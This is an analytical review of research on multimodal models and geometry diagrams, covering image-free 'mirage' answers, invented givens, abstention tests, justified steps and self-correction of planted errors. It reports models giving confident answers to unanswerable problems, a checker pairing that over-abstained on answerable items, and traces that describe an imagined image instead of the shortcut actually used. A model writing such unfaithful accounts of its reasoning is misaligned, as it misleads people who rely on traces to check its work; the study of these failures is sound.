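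None of the six is a benchmark of diagram mathematics, and Phantom-0 has no mathematics category either. Three of the six are medical or biological and two use video. The closest is MMMU-Pro, which has 1,730 multiple-choice questions in 30 academic subjects and whose parent benchmark, MMMU, includes maths. The published counts for three of the models give these scores on MMMU-Pro:

| Model | With images | Without images | Share kept |
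|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% |

The share kept understates how much the models use the diagrams. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%, about half of each score in the third column.

Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy gained by adding them. Their own counts contradict this in two cases. For example, on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points.

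There is direct evidence that the models use images when they have them. Removing every MMMU-Pro question that any of the three models in the table had answered correctly without its image left 428 questions. GPT-5.1 answered 67.1% of these correctly with the image. The mirages show that models can write convincing perception steps without an image, but not that they ignore the images they receive.

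#### Telling the model to guess

In a further test, GPT-5.1 answered the same questions without images under two prompts. One didn't mention that the image was missing. The other said the image had been removed and told the model to take its best guess and give a reason. The model was less accurate with the guessing prompt on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was lower with that prompt in 23 subjects, higher in 5, and the same in 2.

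Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has two modes, and that acting as if an image were present lets it use patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when it knowingly guesses. This may be right, but the experiment covers only one model, and the extra instruction might lower accuracy for a simpler reason, such as making the model more cautious or less thorough.

When models answer without an image, their reasoning traces often leave out the shortcut that led to the answer and instead describe an image from which that answer would follow. In geometry, an invented given such as ∠CAB = 55° could arise in the same way, if the model reaches an answer first and then chooses a premise to fit it.

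### Mirage Probes: two behaviours or one?

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, argue that mirages are two distinct behaviours. With a textual bias, the model answers from the wording of the question and ignores visual information. With a spurious image, it builds false visual content internally and answers as though it had seen it. On the circle problem, a textual bias might produce 70° because that is a common answer in such exercises. A spurious image might place C at the middle of the arc, and the model would then reason from two equal sides.

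The researchers needed labels to look for these behaviours in responses to real images. Nobody can tell from a response alone whether it is a mirage, so they asked each question with and without its image. If the two responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the response to the real image mirage-like. If the response without the image expressed uncertainty or said that the model needed the image, they labelled the response to the real image non-mirage-like. They also had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. The rewording sometimes changed the label, which gave them pairs with the same image and almost the same text but different labels.

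They then trained linear probes to predict the label from the internal activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Random guessing would score 50%. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, the probes trained on these pairs scored 75.0% for Ovis and 72.0% for Qwen. On MMMU-Pro, the benchmark closest to diagram maths, they scored 65.0% and 57.8%. A simple classifier given only the words of the responses scored 57.7% and 54.8% there, so the internal activations added only three points for Qwen.

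Another kind of probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, did far better, at 90.8% and 79.4% on MMMU-Pro. But the labels depend on how much the responses with and without the image differ. The probe's input therefore contains a version of the answer, so its high score is weak evidence of a separate mirage mechanism.

The argument for two behaviours rests on a comparison between benchmarks. Ben-Levi and colleagues define a Prior Harnessing Index, which measures how much the question text alone raises the model's probability of the correct answer a*:

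PHI = log p(a* | question) − log p(a* | null prompt)

The null prompt is "What is the answer?". For Ovis, the average is 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question text typically makes the right answer about 3.3 times as likely as with the null prompt (assuming natural logarithms). On VQA-RAD the average is −0.41, so the text makes the right answer less likely, yet mirage-like responses are still very common. Since the wording doesn't help there, the researchers suggest that the model is inventing visual content.

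A simpler possibility is that the model has a default answer. Many VQA-RAD questions can be answered yes or no, and a model with a default would give the same response with and without the image, even if it formed no internal picture. Ben-Levi and colleagues call their division a hypothesis and say their evidence is correlational. Changing the relevant activations and checking whether the invented details change would be a much stronger test.

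Rewording geometry problems to remove telltale phrases might prevent a textual bias, but it wouldn't help if the model had represented two unequal sides as equal.

### GeoChallenge: the same problem with and without its figure

In the MIRAGE tests, the missing image often held information that the solver needed. *GeoChallenge* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite situation, in which the text states every condition and the figure only illustrates them. It contains 90,279 computer-generated geometry proof problems. Each problem lists four statements, any number of which may be true, and a solver gets credit only for choosing all the true ones and no others. Random guessing scores 6.25% on average.

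| Solver | Text and figure | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.5% | 14.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.8% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24.5% | 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.0% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.6% | 51.2% |
| People | 94.7% | 42.9% |

The table leaves out OpenAI's o3 because its published scores with the figure match o3-mini's scores without the figure in every column. One of those rows is probably a copying error.

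Including the figure raises the score of each of the three older models by about four points. The newer models' scores are less comparable. Most results come from a sample of 908 problems, but the with-figure percentages for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on the easy and hard subsets don't correspond to whole numbers of problems in that sample. They do fit a set of about 112 to 114 problems. At that size, Claude's gain of six points could be chance. Gemini 3 Pro's drop of 13 points is harder to attribute to chance, but with the figure it selected only 1.04 statements per problem, compared with 1.66 for people, which suggests that it often finished without a usable answer.

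Zhang and colleagues conclude that people rely heavily on diagrams and that models ground their reasoning in them only weakly. The human result needs caution, though, because it comes from two graduate-level testers who had three minutes per problem, which is very little time to reconstruct a complicated figure from text. The researchers also acknowledge that many items can be answered by looking at the diagram, without a full derivation. These diagrams are accurate, so a person who judges two lengths equal by eye will usually be right. Under the GRE's rules, that judgment would be an invented given. The human score of 94.7% therefore partly reflects judging by eye, which a grader of written proofs would penalise.

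### Does a good solver need the picture?

One reply to GeoChallenge is that a model does nothing wrong by ignoring the figure when the text is complete, and this seems right for its problems. The answer key comes from a symbolic engine that derives conclusions from the formal premises without using the rendered figure. The best text-only model, Qwen3-235B in its thinking version, scored 75.6%, and the best model with figures, GPT-5-nano, scored 75.9%. A solver that ignores the drawing also can't be misled by sides that only look equal.

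However, ordinary problem texts are seldom complete in this sense. They usually state exact properties, such as equal lengths, and leave the order of points and the position of lines to the diagram. *Reliable Proof Generation with LLMs via Analogical Retrieval and Symbolic Verification* (2025) reports that a model given only text wrote BOD + BOA = AOD for three angles at O, when the correct relation was BOD = BOA + AOD. The researchers attribute the error to the lack of a diagram. They saw fewer such mistakes on straight lines, where the text stated which points were collinear.

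Some facts are also awkward to put into words. *Position* (2025), which argues that current models reason without really using vision, cites as examples whether two segments intersect and which regions are connected. *MIRROR* (2026), which compares text and image versions of the same geometry problems, found failures with both versions. A model may solve a problem from the text but not from the image, but an image can also make a structure obvious that the text obscures.

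The reply therefore applies to problems like GeoChallenge's, but not to problems where the figure supplies data, such as the coordinate problems on which GPT-5.2's score fell 31 points without the figure.

#### Solving is not drawing

If models can solve geometry problems without the figure, they might be constructing one internally. Peng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Is Not Drawing*, tested whether models can produce a correct figure. They collected 954 olympiad geometry problems that need no image and asked five models to draw the figure for each in Asymptote, a programming language for diagrams. The models were GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

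On average, 36.14% of the programs ran. GPT-5.4-mini graded the diagrams against human-made ones, and the average score was 46.6 out of 100. All five models scored slightly lower with the full reference solution than without it.

Peng and colleagues conclude that models solve olympiad geometry much better than they draw it. The gap is probably real, but they didn't measure it on the same problems. Their solving scores are published results on AIME 2025, an American contest that covers more than geometry, and some belong to other models in the same product line. A program can also fail to run because of a syntax error, which has nothing to do with geometry. The judge compares each diagram with a single reference, so a correct drawing with a different layout may lose marks.

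*UniG2U-Bench* (2026) found that diagrams drawn by models often fail to preserve the stated angles, parallels and tangencies, or omit right-angle marks. A model that sketches a figure and then reasons from it could therefore mistake an error in its own sketch for a given.

### Do models abstain when the problem can't be solved?

If someone deletes the 140° from the circle problem, angle ACB cannot be determined, so any numerical answer depends on an invented given. Several groups have built tests on this principle by removing conditions or adding contradictory ones.

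Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?*, used GPT-4o to insert seven kinds of flaw into problems from two visual maths benchmarks, MathVision and MathVista, with 300 problems for each kind. They gave each problem to ten models twice, once on its own and once with an instruction to check the premises for errors. The table shows how often four of the models pointed out the flaw.

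| Model | Missing condition | Missing, told to check | Contradictory conditions | Contradictory, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 48.0% | 3.3% | 39.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7% | 33.7% | 4.0% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.7% | 45.7% | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.3% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 9.3% |

Without a warning, the models rarely objected. But the scores for missing conditions should be given much less weight, because Yang and colleagues count a condition as missing if it is absent from the text, even if the figure still shows it. A model that reads the condition from the figure and solves the problem has done nothing wrong. This affects the contradiction scores less. Scores improved after a warning, but every problem in the dataset contains a flaw, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. The test needs some sound problems to measure how much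 of the improvement comes from detecting flaws.

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) took MMMU questions in ten technical subjects, including maths, and made about half of the 553 items unanswerable, for example by masking part of the image or removing a constraint. Under an ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 1.2% of the unanswerable items and GPT-5 on 4.9%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference (1.6% and 4.8%).

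Prompts that stressed the consequences of a wrong answer raised abstention to 41.7% for Claude and 37.2% for GPT-5. Claude's accuracy on the answerable items fell only from 60.7% to 59.7%, while GPT-5's fell from 68.3% to 61.8%. For Claude, at least, much of the failure to abstain therefore comes from answering by default, not from an inability to notice the gap. Adding a second agent to check the first one's answer led to too much abstention. With Claude in both roles, the pair abstained on 82.9% of the unanswerable items but got only 38.2% of the answerable ones right.

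Madhusudhan and colleagues also found that models abstain when evidence is absent but try to reconcile evidence that is degraded or contradictory. In geometry, a model could choose between two inconsistent labels without mentioning the conflict.

These numbers are for models from 2024 and 2025, and neither test gives a rate for plane geometry alone. They are still better evidence on invented givens than SolidGeo's hallucination rates.

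But abstaining isn't always the best response. *Soohak* (2026), a research-level maths benchmark, gives credit on flawed questions only if the solver identifies the flaw, so a bare refusal fails. *FlowEdit* (2026) argues that a contradictory problem usually has several answers, one for each consistent set of conditions. If the text gave angle AOB as 140° and the figure marked it 110°, a good response would report the conflict and give both possible values of angle ACB, 70° and 55°. A problem with a missing condition can also have a useful answer. Without a value for angle AOB, a solver can still conclude that angle ACB is half of it.

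## Arithmetic without a reason, and correct readings that go unused

The 210 trace for the circle problem contains no misread labels or invented givens, so its only fault is the subtraction, 210° − 140°. A grader needs a definition of a justified step to mark the subtraction as unsupported.

### What a justified calculation looks like

*GeoBench* offers a precise definition, because a program called TrustGeoGen generates its problems and records how every result follows from earlier ones. The record is a reasoning graph:

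G = (P, S, R, ↪)

P contains the premises, such as "A, B and C are collinear" or AB = 3. S contains the derived states, which are facts proved along the way, and R contains the rules. The arrow ↪ stands for the collection of steps. Each step has the form (Sᵣ, r, s′), meaning that applying the rule r to a set Sᵣ of premises and earlier states gives the new state s′. To extract a solution, the program follows the steps backwards from the goal until only premises remain.

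A calculation in a trace is justified if it matches a step in such a graph, or a short chain of steps combined into one. In the correct proof, the inputs are ∠AOB = 140° and the position of C on the major arc, the rule is the inscribed angle theorem, and the new state is ∠ACB = 70°. In the 210 trace, no premise or earlier state supplies the 210, and if it comes from 70 + 140, the step uses its own conclusion as an input. The geometry solver in *BiNSGPS* (2026) is built on a similar graph and guards against such circular reasoning by storing with each derived fact a pointer to its parent facts and to the rule that produced it.

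Whether a step counts as justified depends on the rules in R, and fewer steps look unjustified when the rules allow more. *GeoBench* has 42 rules, including one that relates central and inscribed angles, but also a broad one called "angle chasing" and a "numerical check" that verifies a property by computing it.

An unjustified calculation often uses a real theorem in the wrong place. When Yue and Qu had GPT-5.4 check traces from a small text-only model, the most common first errors were invented relations and theorems applied before their conditions were established. Typical cases included mismatched sides in ratios from similar triangles, and choosing between the minor and major arc without proof (110° or 70° in the circle problem). Some traces also contained unsupported algebraic steps, but simple arithmetic slips weren't the main problem. The checker may have been too strict, since about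 12% of its rejections concerned facts that the text didn't fully settle, such as the order of points on an arc.

### Can models find their way around the graph?

*GeoBench* turns its graphs into 1,021 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Two of its six tasks test perception. The other four test whether a model can identify which premise a solution doesn't need, what has to be established just before the conclusion, which theorem the solution didn't use, and where a failed solution first went wrong.

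| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded premise | 44.0% | 52.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 77.5% |
| Sub-goal | 57.5% | 67.5% | 87.0% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Unused theorem | 35.1% | 45.0% | 45.0% | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| First faulty step | 23.8% | 21.8% | 18.4% | 22.5% | 52.9% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the people were experts with doctorates. Guessing gets about 25%, and by that standard every model in the table failed at locating the faulty step. However, the failed solutions come from the same verified graph as the correct ones, so their individual steps are valid deductions, and the "faulty" step is the first one that leads away from the goal. The scores therefore don't show whether models can recognise an unjustified calculation. Models were nevertheless prompted to find the initial erroneous step, and according to the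 failure analysis they mostly looked for an incorrect deduction, which is the ordinary meaning of the words. Even the experts got only about half of these questions right.

The premise task has a similar problem, because a premise that one proof doesn't use may be essential to another. One published question lists the equal sides, parallel sides and right angles of a square ABCD as separate premises. Its options include BC = CD and AB ∥ CD, which both follow from other premises on the list. A proof could omit either one, but the answer key accepts only one answer.

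*GeoBench* concludes that filtering premises and choosing sub-goals are critical to solving problems. Across 12 models, the rank correlation with accuracy on the benchmark's own numerical problems was 0.98 for premise filtering, 0.89 for sub-goals and only 0.40 for reading numbers off the figure. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, read numbers more accurately than o3 (87.5% against 81.0%) but solved only 11.7% of the problems, while o3 solved 53.3%. Stronger models tend to be better at everything, so the high correlations don't show that training a model to filter premises would make it a better solver.

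#### When asking for a trace doesn't help

The researchers also asked several Qwen models and GPT-4o to answer either directly or after thinking step by step. Thinking step by step helped slightly with geometric relations, unneeded premises and sub-goals. Results were mixed for reading numbers and for unused theorems, and consistently worse for the faulty step.

They suspect that the failed solution in the prompt leads the model's own reasoning astray. A longer trace may also give the model more room to search for an invalid deduction that isn't there. I wouldn't conclude much from a drop between scores that are all close to chance on a 147-question task.

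### Changing 140° to 100°

Changing the label to 100°, which makes the right answer 50°, revealed unsupported reasoning in both the isosceles trace and the 210 trace. The same test can also show that a seemingly arbitrary calculation has a valid reason behind it.

| Calculation | Label 140° | Label 100° |
|---|---|---|
| Half of ∠AOB | 70° | 50° |
| Isosceles trace: 180° − 2 × 55° | 70° | 70° |
| 210° − ∠AOB | 70° | 110° |
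| 90° − ∠OAB | 70° | 50° |

The last row is a new shortcut. Suppose a trace correctly works out that ∠OAB = 20°, because triangle OAB is isosceles, and then writes "∠ACB = 90° − 20° = 70°" with no explanation. This looks as arbitrary as subtracting from 210, but it survives the change of label. The angles of triangle OAB add up to 180°, so

∠OAB = (180° − ∠AOB) / 2 = 90° − ∠AOB / 2,

and therefore 90° − ∠OAB is half of ∠AOB, which is ∠ACB for every position of C on the major arc. The step has a valid reason that the trace leaves out. A strict grader would still deduct marks for the gap, but two extra lines would fill it, while no extra lines can turn 210° − ∠AOB into a theorem. What the test can't reveal is whether the model knew the identity or stumbled on it.

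Changing the label once is enough to check a simple formula. If a formula of the form a + b∠AOB gives the right answer at both 140° and 100°, it must equal half of ∠AOB.

The test misses some invented givens. Suppose a trace assumes CA = CB but also uses the 140°. By symmetry, angles AOC and BOC are 110° each, the base angles at C are 35° each, and ∠ACB is 70°. With a label of 100°, the same argument gives 25° + 25° = 50°, which is also correct. The argument gives the right answer for every label, but it proves the result only for C at the middle of the arc. We would have to move C to expose this assumption.

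A real model writes a fresh trace for the new figure, which also complicates testing. It might now write "150° − 100° = 50°". Both answers would be right, but the constant would have changed from 210 to 150 for no reason, a sign that the model got the answer some other way. The test needs to compare the calculations as well as the answers.

#### Ten versions of the same problem

Azmi, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-ρ*, tested models on changed problems at a much larger scale. They wrote 606 science and maths problems as programs that draw new figures with different values, shapes, colours or functions and compute the new answers. Every model attempted ten versions of each problem. On the 199 maths problems, GPT-5.4 answered 90.3% of the individual versions correctly, but it got all ten versions right for only 72.4% of the problems. The corresponding scores were 86.2% and 66.3% for Gemini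 2.5 Pro, and 61.5% and 25.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

The gap is smaller than chance would produce. If GPT-5.4 had failed 9.7% of versions at random, it would have solved all ten versions of only about 36% of the problems. Its failures were concentrated in fewer problems, averaging about 3.5 wrong versions in each problem where it made any mistake. It solved some problems reliably and others only for certain versions. This could be caused by an unjustified method or by a figure that is harder to read with some values, and the scores aren't enough to tell which.

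In one example, a line cuts a parabola at A and B, and the task is to find the x-coordinate of the point T where the tangent is parallel to AB. GPT-5.4 solved one version and failed another, whose correct answer was 0.01. The failed trace includes a remark about a symmetry around x = 0.01, but the model then switched to a different method.

The remark nearly solved the problem. If the curve is ax² + bx + c and the x-coordinates of A and B are p and q, the line has slope a(p + q) + b, while the tangent at x has slope 2ax + b. These slopes are equal when x = (p + q) / 2, so T is always halfway between A and B horizontally. The trace contained the right number, but the model didn't use it.

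### Facts that a model states and then drops

In a reasoning graph, an unjustified calculation has no valid step leading into it. A model can also read the diagram correctly but take no step from that reading to the answer. *Faithful-MR1* (2026), which is mainly about training models to use the image, measures how often this happens in 788 responses to the vision-only version of MathVerse.

Gemini 3 Flash first used each image and its correct answer to list the visual facts that any solution would need. It then judged whether a model's response states each fact correctly and whether the derivation uses it. A fact counts as used only if its correct value enters a calculation or deduction that leads to the answer and nothing later in the response contradicts it.

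The instructions to Gemini illustrate the difference with an angle AOB labelled 140°. The solver in the example states the label correctly, but then recalls that an inscribed angle is "typically half of 90" and answers 45°, so the 140° counts as stated but not used.

The second column below covers only facts that the response stated correctly. The third column is the share of all critical facts that a response both stated correctly and used, which is the product of the first two columns.

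| Model | Facts stated correctly | Of these, used consistently | Stated and used | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-SR1-7B | 74.6% | 49.4% | 36.9% | 41.8% |
| Vision-R1-7B | 70.2% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base model) | 65.2% | 63.3% | 41.3% | 26.5% |
| Base model trained with VPPO | 65.1% | 62.9% | 40.9% | 41.9% |
| Base model trained with Faithful-MR1 | 61.3% | 66.7% | 40.9% | 45.1% |

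Vision-SR1 states the most facts correctly but fails to use about half of them. The paper calls the second column "faithful use", but that measure only compares two parts of the same written text, so it doesn't test faithfulness in the older sense.

#### Four ways to lose a correct reading

In the clearest example, Vision-SR1 correctly gives angles 1 and 3 as 55° each, but later in the derivation it gives angle 1 as 125° and never corrects the error. The model may have switched to the neighbouring angle on a straight line, since 180 − 55 = 125, but the trace contains no reason for the change.

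In a second example, BD bisects angle ABC, CD is parallel to AB, and the figure marks angle DCB as 70°. The task is to find angle CDB. Vision-SR1 writes that angles DBC and CDB both equal x, so it only needs to solve 2x + 70° = 180° to get 55°. Instead, it halves the 70° because the problem includes a bisector, although BD bisects a different angle. The result, 35°, isn't one of the options. After repeating much the same paragraph about 25 times, the model answers 30°.

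The other two are harder to classify. A model trained with VPPO has to find the height of a cone made by rolling up a flat sector with radius 6 and an angle of 120°. The sector's arc becomes the edge of the base, so the base has radius 2 and the height is √(36 − 4) = 4√2. In its trace, the model places the 120° angle at the tip of the cone and gets 3√3. The paper presents this as a correct reading that went unused, but it looks more like a misread label, because the model read the number correctly but assigned it to the wrong angle.

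The last example has two tangents, PA and PB, to a circle with centre O, and an inscribed angle ACB of 65°. Perception-R1 uses the 65° reading correctly, doubling it to get 130° for angle AOB. It then writes 360° − 90° − 90° − 130° = 140° − 130° = 50°. The correct answer is 50°, although 140 − 130 is 10. The model then abandons this answer, computes 180° − 65° = 115° without a valid reason, and finally answers 130°.

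#### Does accuracy follow use?

*Faithful-MR1* argues that accuracy depends more directly on whether models use the facts than on whether they state them, but its own table gives little support for this. The base model and the version trained with VPPO use almost the same share of their stated facts, 63.3% and 62.9%, but their accuracies are 26.5% and 41.9%. Vision-SR1 and the VPPO model have almost the same accuracy, although their use rates differ by 13.5 points. Across all five models, the correlation between use and accuracy is slightly negative (−0.16), but five models are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

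The third column gives another reason for doubt, since the Faithful-MR1 model both states and uses 40.9% of the critical facts, compared with 41.3% for the base model. Its use rate is higher because it states fewer of these facts, not because it uses more of them in its derivations.

Most of VPPO's 15.4-point gain must therefore come from something these two measures don't capture. Better deduction is one possible explanation, because neither measure counts the errors of logic and arithmetic that Gemini noted. A model can use a fact in an invalid calculation and still get credit for using it.

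The vision-only format may also matter. On MathVerse overall, the same two models scored 45.6% and 49.5%, a gap of only 3.9 points. The base model might have particular trouble with questions printed inside the image, for example by misreading what it has to find.

None of this proves that using the critical facts is unimportant, because averages over whole models measure the effect poorly. A more informative test would compare a single model's accuracy on problems where it used every critical fact with its accuracy on the rest.

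### Is there a separate bottleneck?

Chung and colleagues looked for the same failure without relying on a judge to interpret traces. They use the term "multimodal-specific error" for cases where a model answers all their perception probes for a problem correctly and solves a text version that states every fact in the figure, but fails to solve the problem from the diagram. Reinforcement learning reduced perception and reasoning errors in the models they studied, but multimodal-specific errors made up a growing share of the errors that remained.

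Part of that growth results from how errors are classified. If a model learns to read a fact but still fails the problem, the failure moves into the new category. The probes also specify which fact to read, whereas solving the problem requires selecting the relevant parts of the figure. A multimodal-specific error could therefore mean that the model never searched the figure for the fact while solving the problem.

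*MM-OPD* (Tong, Lou and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence that models have trouble choosing among facts they have already written down. In one example, the model states the relevant values in the right order in its trace, but bases its next step on other, misleading information. The comparison it then makes would be valid if that premise were right.

To see whether this was common, they measured attention in Qwen3.5-4B on 600 examples, a third of them maths problems. Let C be the average attention from the answer to words expressing correct evidence, and X the average attention to words expressing distracting evidence. Their score is

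F = log₂(C / X),

which is positive when the correct evidence gets more attention. With an image as input, F was negative at every layer they measured. When they replaced the image with a caption or with the code that draws it, F was positive at every layer. The replacement also raised accuracy by 10.2 to 23.6 percentage points across the datasets and the models they tested, which had 4 to 9 billion parameters.

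Tong and colleagues conclude that selecting evidence is a bottleneck between perception and reasoning. The attention pattern fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because attending to a phrase isn't the same as relying on it. The gain in accuracy is ambiguous too, because code that draws a figure contains exact values and coordinates. It therefore removes errors of perception as well as any difficulty in choosing among correct readings. A better control would keep the image and insert the correct facts at the start of the trace. If the model still did worse than it does with the code, faulty readings could no longer explain the difference.

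## Whether models correct a false statement they have already written

After a model writes a false statement in its trace, every later token depends on both that statement and the figure, which stays in the model's input. A model that has written "The figure shows ∠AOB = 110°" could therefore check the figure again, find that the angle is labeled 140°, and correct itself. If models did this reliably, misread labels would rarely affect the answer.

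Ordinary traces are poorly suited to measuring whether models correct their own false statements, because each model makes different mistakes, often about details it couldn't read. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) instead planted the same mistake in every model's trace.

### A planted sentence

The experiment covered ten open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each model received the first sentence of its reasoning trace and wrote the rest. The false first sentence changed one visible fact and implied a particular wrong answer. For example, it said that a tennis player's black shorts were blue. The models also answered each question with a true first sentence, with a neutral one about examining the image carefully, and with no supplied sentence.

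The test has 3,000 items: 1,000 questions about photographs (mostly about colours), 1,000 about charts, and 1,000 competition problems from the public MATH dataset, rendered as page images. For the chart questions, the false sentence misstates a plotted value, and for the maths problems it misstates a printed quantity.

For each model, Lyu and colleagues kept only the items that the model answered correctly both with the true sentence and with no sentence, which showed that it could solve them. They then measured recovery, the share of these items that the model still answered correctly after the false sentence. The table shows results for six of the ten models.

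| Model | Photographs | Charts | Rendered mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 84.0% | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 54.0% | 73.8% | 92.7% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 57.2% | 87.7% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.0% | 57.4% | 84.5% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 19.8% | 40.9% | 61.6% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 16.2% | 38.7% | 50.7% |
| Mean of all ten | 49.8% | 69.1% | 77.6% |

A model that checked everything would still score below 100%, because its answers vary from run to run. A more realistic maximum is the models' accuracy with the neutral sentence, which was 94.3% on photograph items, 96.0% on chart items and 93.6% on maths items. Compared with these figures, the false sentence lowered accuracy by about 45 percentage points on photographs but only 16 on maths.

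For photographs, Lyu and colleagues looked only at questions that a model had answered with at least 99% probability without intervention. Mean recovery was still 47.5%, so poor perception of the images doesn't explain the result.

### Why the mathematics score may flatter the models

The maths items, including the 110 from MATH's geometry category, are pictures of printed text, not geometric figures. Mean recovery on those 110 items was 76.1%. To correct a planted number, a model only has to reread a printed character, which is the part of figure reading that models do best. In a geometric figure, it would also have to work out which angle the number belongs to, so recovery on real diagrams could well be lower than 77.6%.

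Lyu and colleagues suggest that models recover more often on charts and mathematics because a falsified value leads to a less typical result, while a wrong colour is as plausible as the right one. If so, some models recovered without checking the image, because the result looked odd. The misread trace in the circle problem has no odd result to notice, since 55° is as ordinary an answer as 70°. Some models may also remember the original problems, because MATH has been public since 2021.

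Comparing photographs with text helps separate a model's ability to check a statement from its ability to read an image. Lyu and colleagues replaced each photograph with a written description that contained the true fact, and kept the false sentence. Among items that a model could solve in both formats, mean recovery rose from 50% to 86%. Part of this gain comes from clauses the researchers added to descriptions that left out the relevant fact, which made the fact easier to find. But in a check of 500 items, recovery was still 30.5 points higher with text when the description needed no added clause.

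The gap was much smaller for rendered mathematics, where recovery rose from 78% to 87%. Two models, MiMo-VL-7B and ERNIE-4.5-VL, accounted for most of that rise, and the other eight gained about four points on average. Most models can therefore check a statement against an image that contains only clear print almost as well as against text. Checking seems to get harder the more interpretation the image requires.

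### "Looking at the image"

The wording of the false sentence strongly affects recovery. Lyu and colleagues tried it as a bare statement, as a condition given by the problem, and as a first-person observation. They also moved the bare statement from the trace to the user's prompt. The table shows mean recovery for the ten models on 250 items of each type.

| False sentence | Photographs | Charts | Mathematics |
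|---|---|---|---|
| In the trace, bare | 47% | 73% | 81% |
| In the trace, after "The problem gives the following condition:" | 40% | 57% | 65% |
| In the trace, after "Looking at the image," | 34% | 64% | 56% |
| In the user's prompt, bare | 52% | 90% | 88% |

First-person wording reduced recovery most on mathematics, by about 26 points. In one problem, the image shows 2⁸ = 4ˣ and the planted sentence gives the exponent of 2 as 10. MiMo-VL-7B went back to 2⁸ and correctly answered 4 after the bare version of the sentence, but used 2¹⁰ and answered 5 after the "Looking at the image" version.

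Perception steps in real traces usually take this form, as in "The figure shows ∠AOB = 110°", so the 56% may better reflect practice than the 81%. Attributing the false fact to the problem makes it an invented given. Models caught invented givens less often than bare statements in all three domains, though the effect varied a lot between models.

On average, the models rejected the false sentence more often when it came from the user than when it was in their own trace, but Gemma-4-26B did the opposite. Its recovery rate on mathematics was 99.6% when the bare sentence was in its trace and 57.6% when the same sentence was in the prompt. There is some reason for a model to defer to the prompt, as in the *Math Blind* experiment, but that reason doesn't apply to a sentence in its own trace.

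Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models recovered more often. On 500 maths items, the score rose from 73.7% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 92.3% for the 35-billion-parameter model. On photographs, it rose from 14.1% to 50.4%. The study includes no proprietary models, so it doesn't establish how often the strongest systems of 2026 recover.

### Recovering without saying so

A model can reach the right answer without retracting the false sentence. Two language models, Claude and Gemini, labelled 3,000 of the traces. They judged that 55% to 61% of the traces that reached the right answer used the true fact and never mentioned the false one, while 21% to 26% explicitly pointed out the contradiction. Among traces that ended in the planted wrong answer, 2% to 7% noted any conflict with the image.

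A false perception step in a finished trace doesn't mean that the model relied on it. A step-by-step grader can correctly mark the step as ungrounded, but that doesn't show that the step affected the answer. In 742 of the 24,451 traces that began with a false sentence, the model committed to the wrong answer in its reasoning and then gave the right one.

### Can models learn to check?

The easiest remedy is to add a reminder. Lyu and colleagues followed the planted sentence with "Let me check this condition against the image." This raised recovery on photographs by 2 to 15 points for all ten models. On mathematics, the effect ranged from a gain of 13.5 points for ERNIE-4.5-VL to a loss of 13.5 points for GLM-4.1V-9B.

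The reminder can also lower accuracy when the planted sentence is true. In one chart problem, Qwen3.6-35B verified the sentence and answered "True" instead of calculating the requested difference. On charts, its accuracy was 79.6% after a true sentence and the reminder, compared with 98.9% after the neutral sentence.

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained two models on traces that start with a false sentence, check it against the image and reach the right answer. They trained a control group of models on traces that cover the same items but start with a true sentence. The table gives recovery on new items from all three domains.

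| Model and wording | Before training | Control training | Recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B, bare | 61.1% | 69.6% | 88.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, "Looking at the image" | 43.8% | 63.9% | 87.3% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, bare | 70.3% | 58.8% | 85.2% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, "Looking at the image" | 54.8% | 57.2% | 82.8% |

Training used only bare statements, so the gains on first-person wording show that the models learned more than how to respond to one phrasing. Accuracy after a true sentence stayed above 93%, so they had not learned to reject every opening statement. For MiMo-VL-7B, the comparison with the control exaggerates the benefit because control training made the model run out of space on 230 of 750 items, up from 48 before training, and these count as failures. The gain of about 15 points over the original model is a fairer measure.

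The false statement was always the first sentence in both training and testing. A model could therefore learn to correct errors in its opening sentence but still fail to correct a misread label halfway through a proof.

### Errors the model makes itself

For their planted errors, Lyu and colleagues chose items that the model could solve, so looking at the image again would normally give the right fact. A model that misreads 140° as 110° on its own may read 110° again on a second look. This suggests that models correct their own misreadings less often than planted errors.

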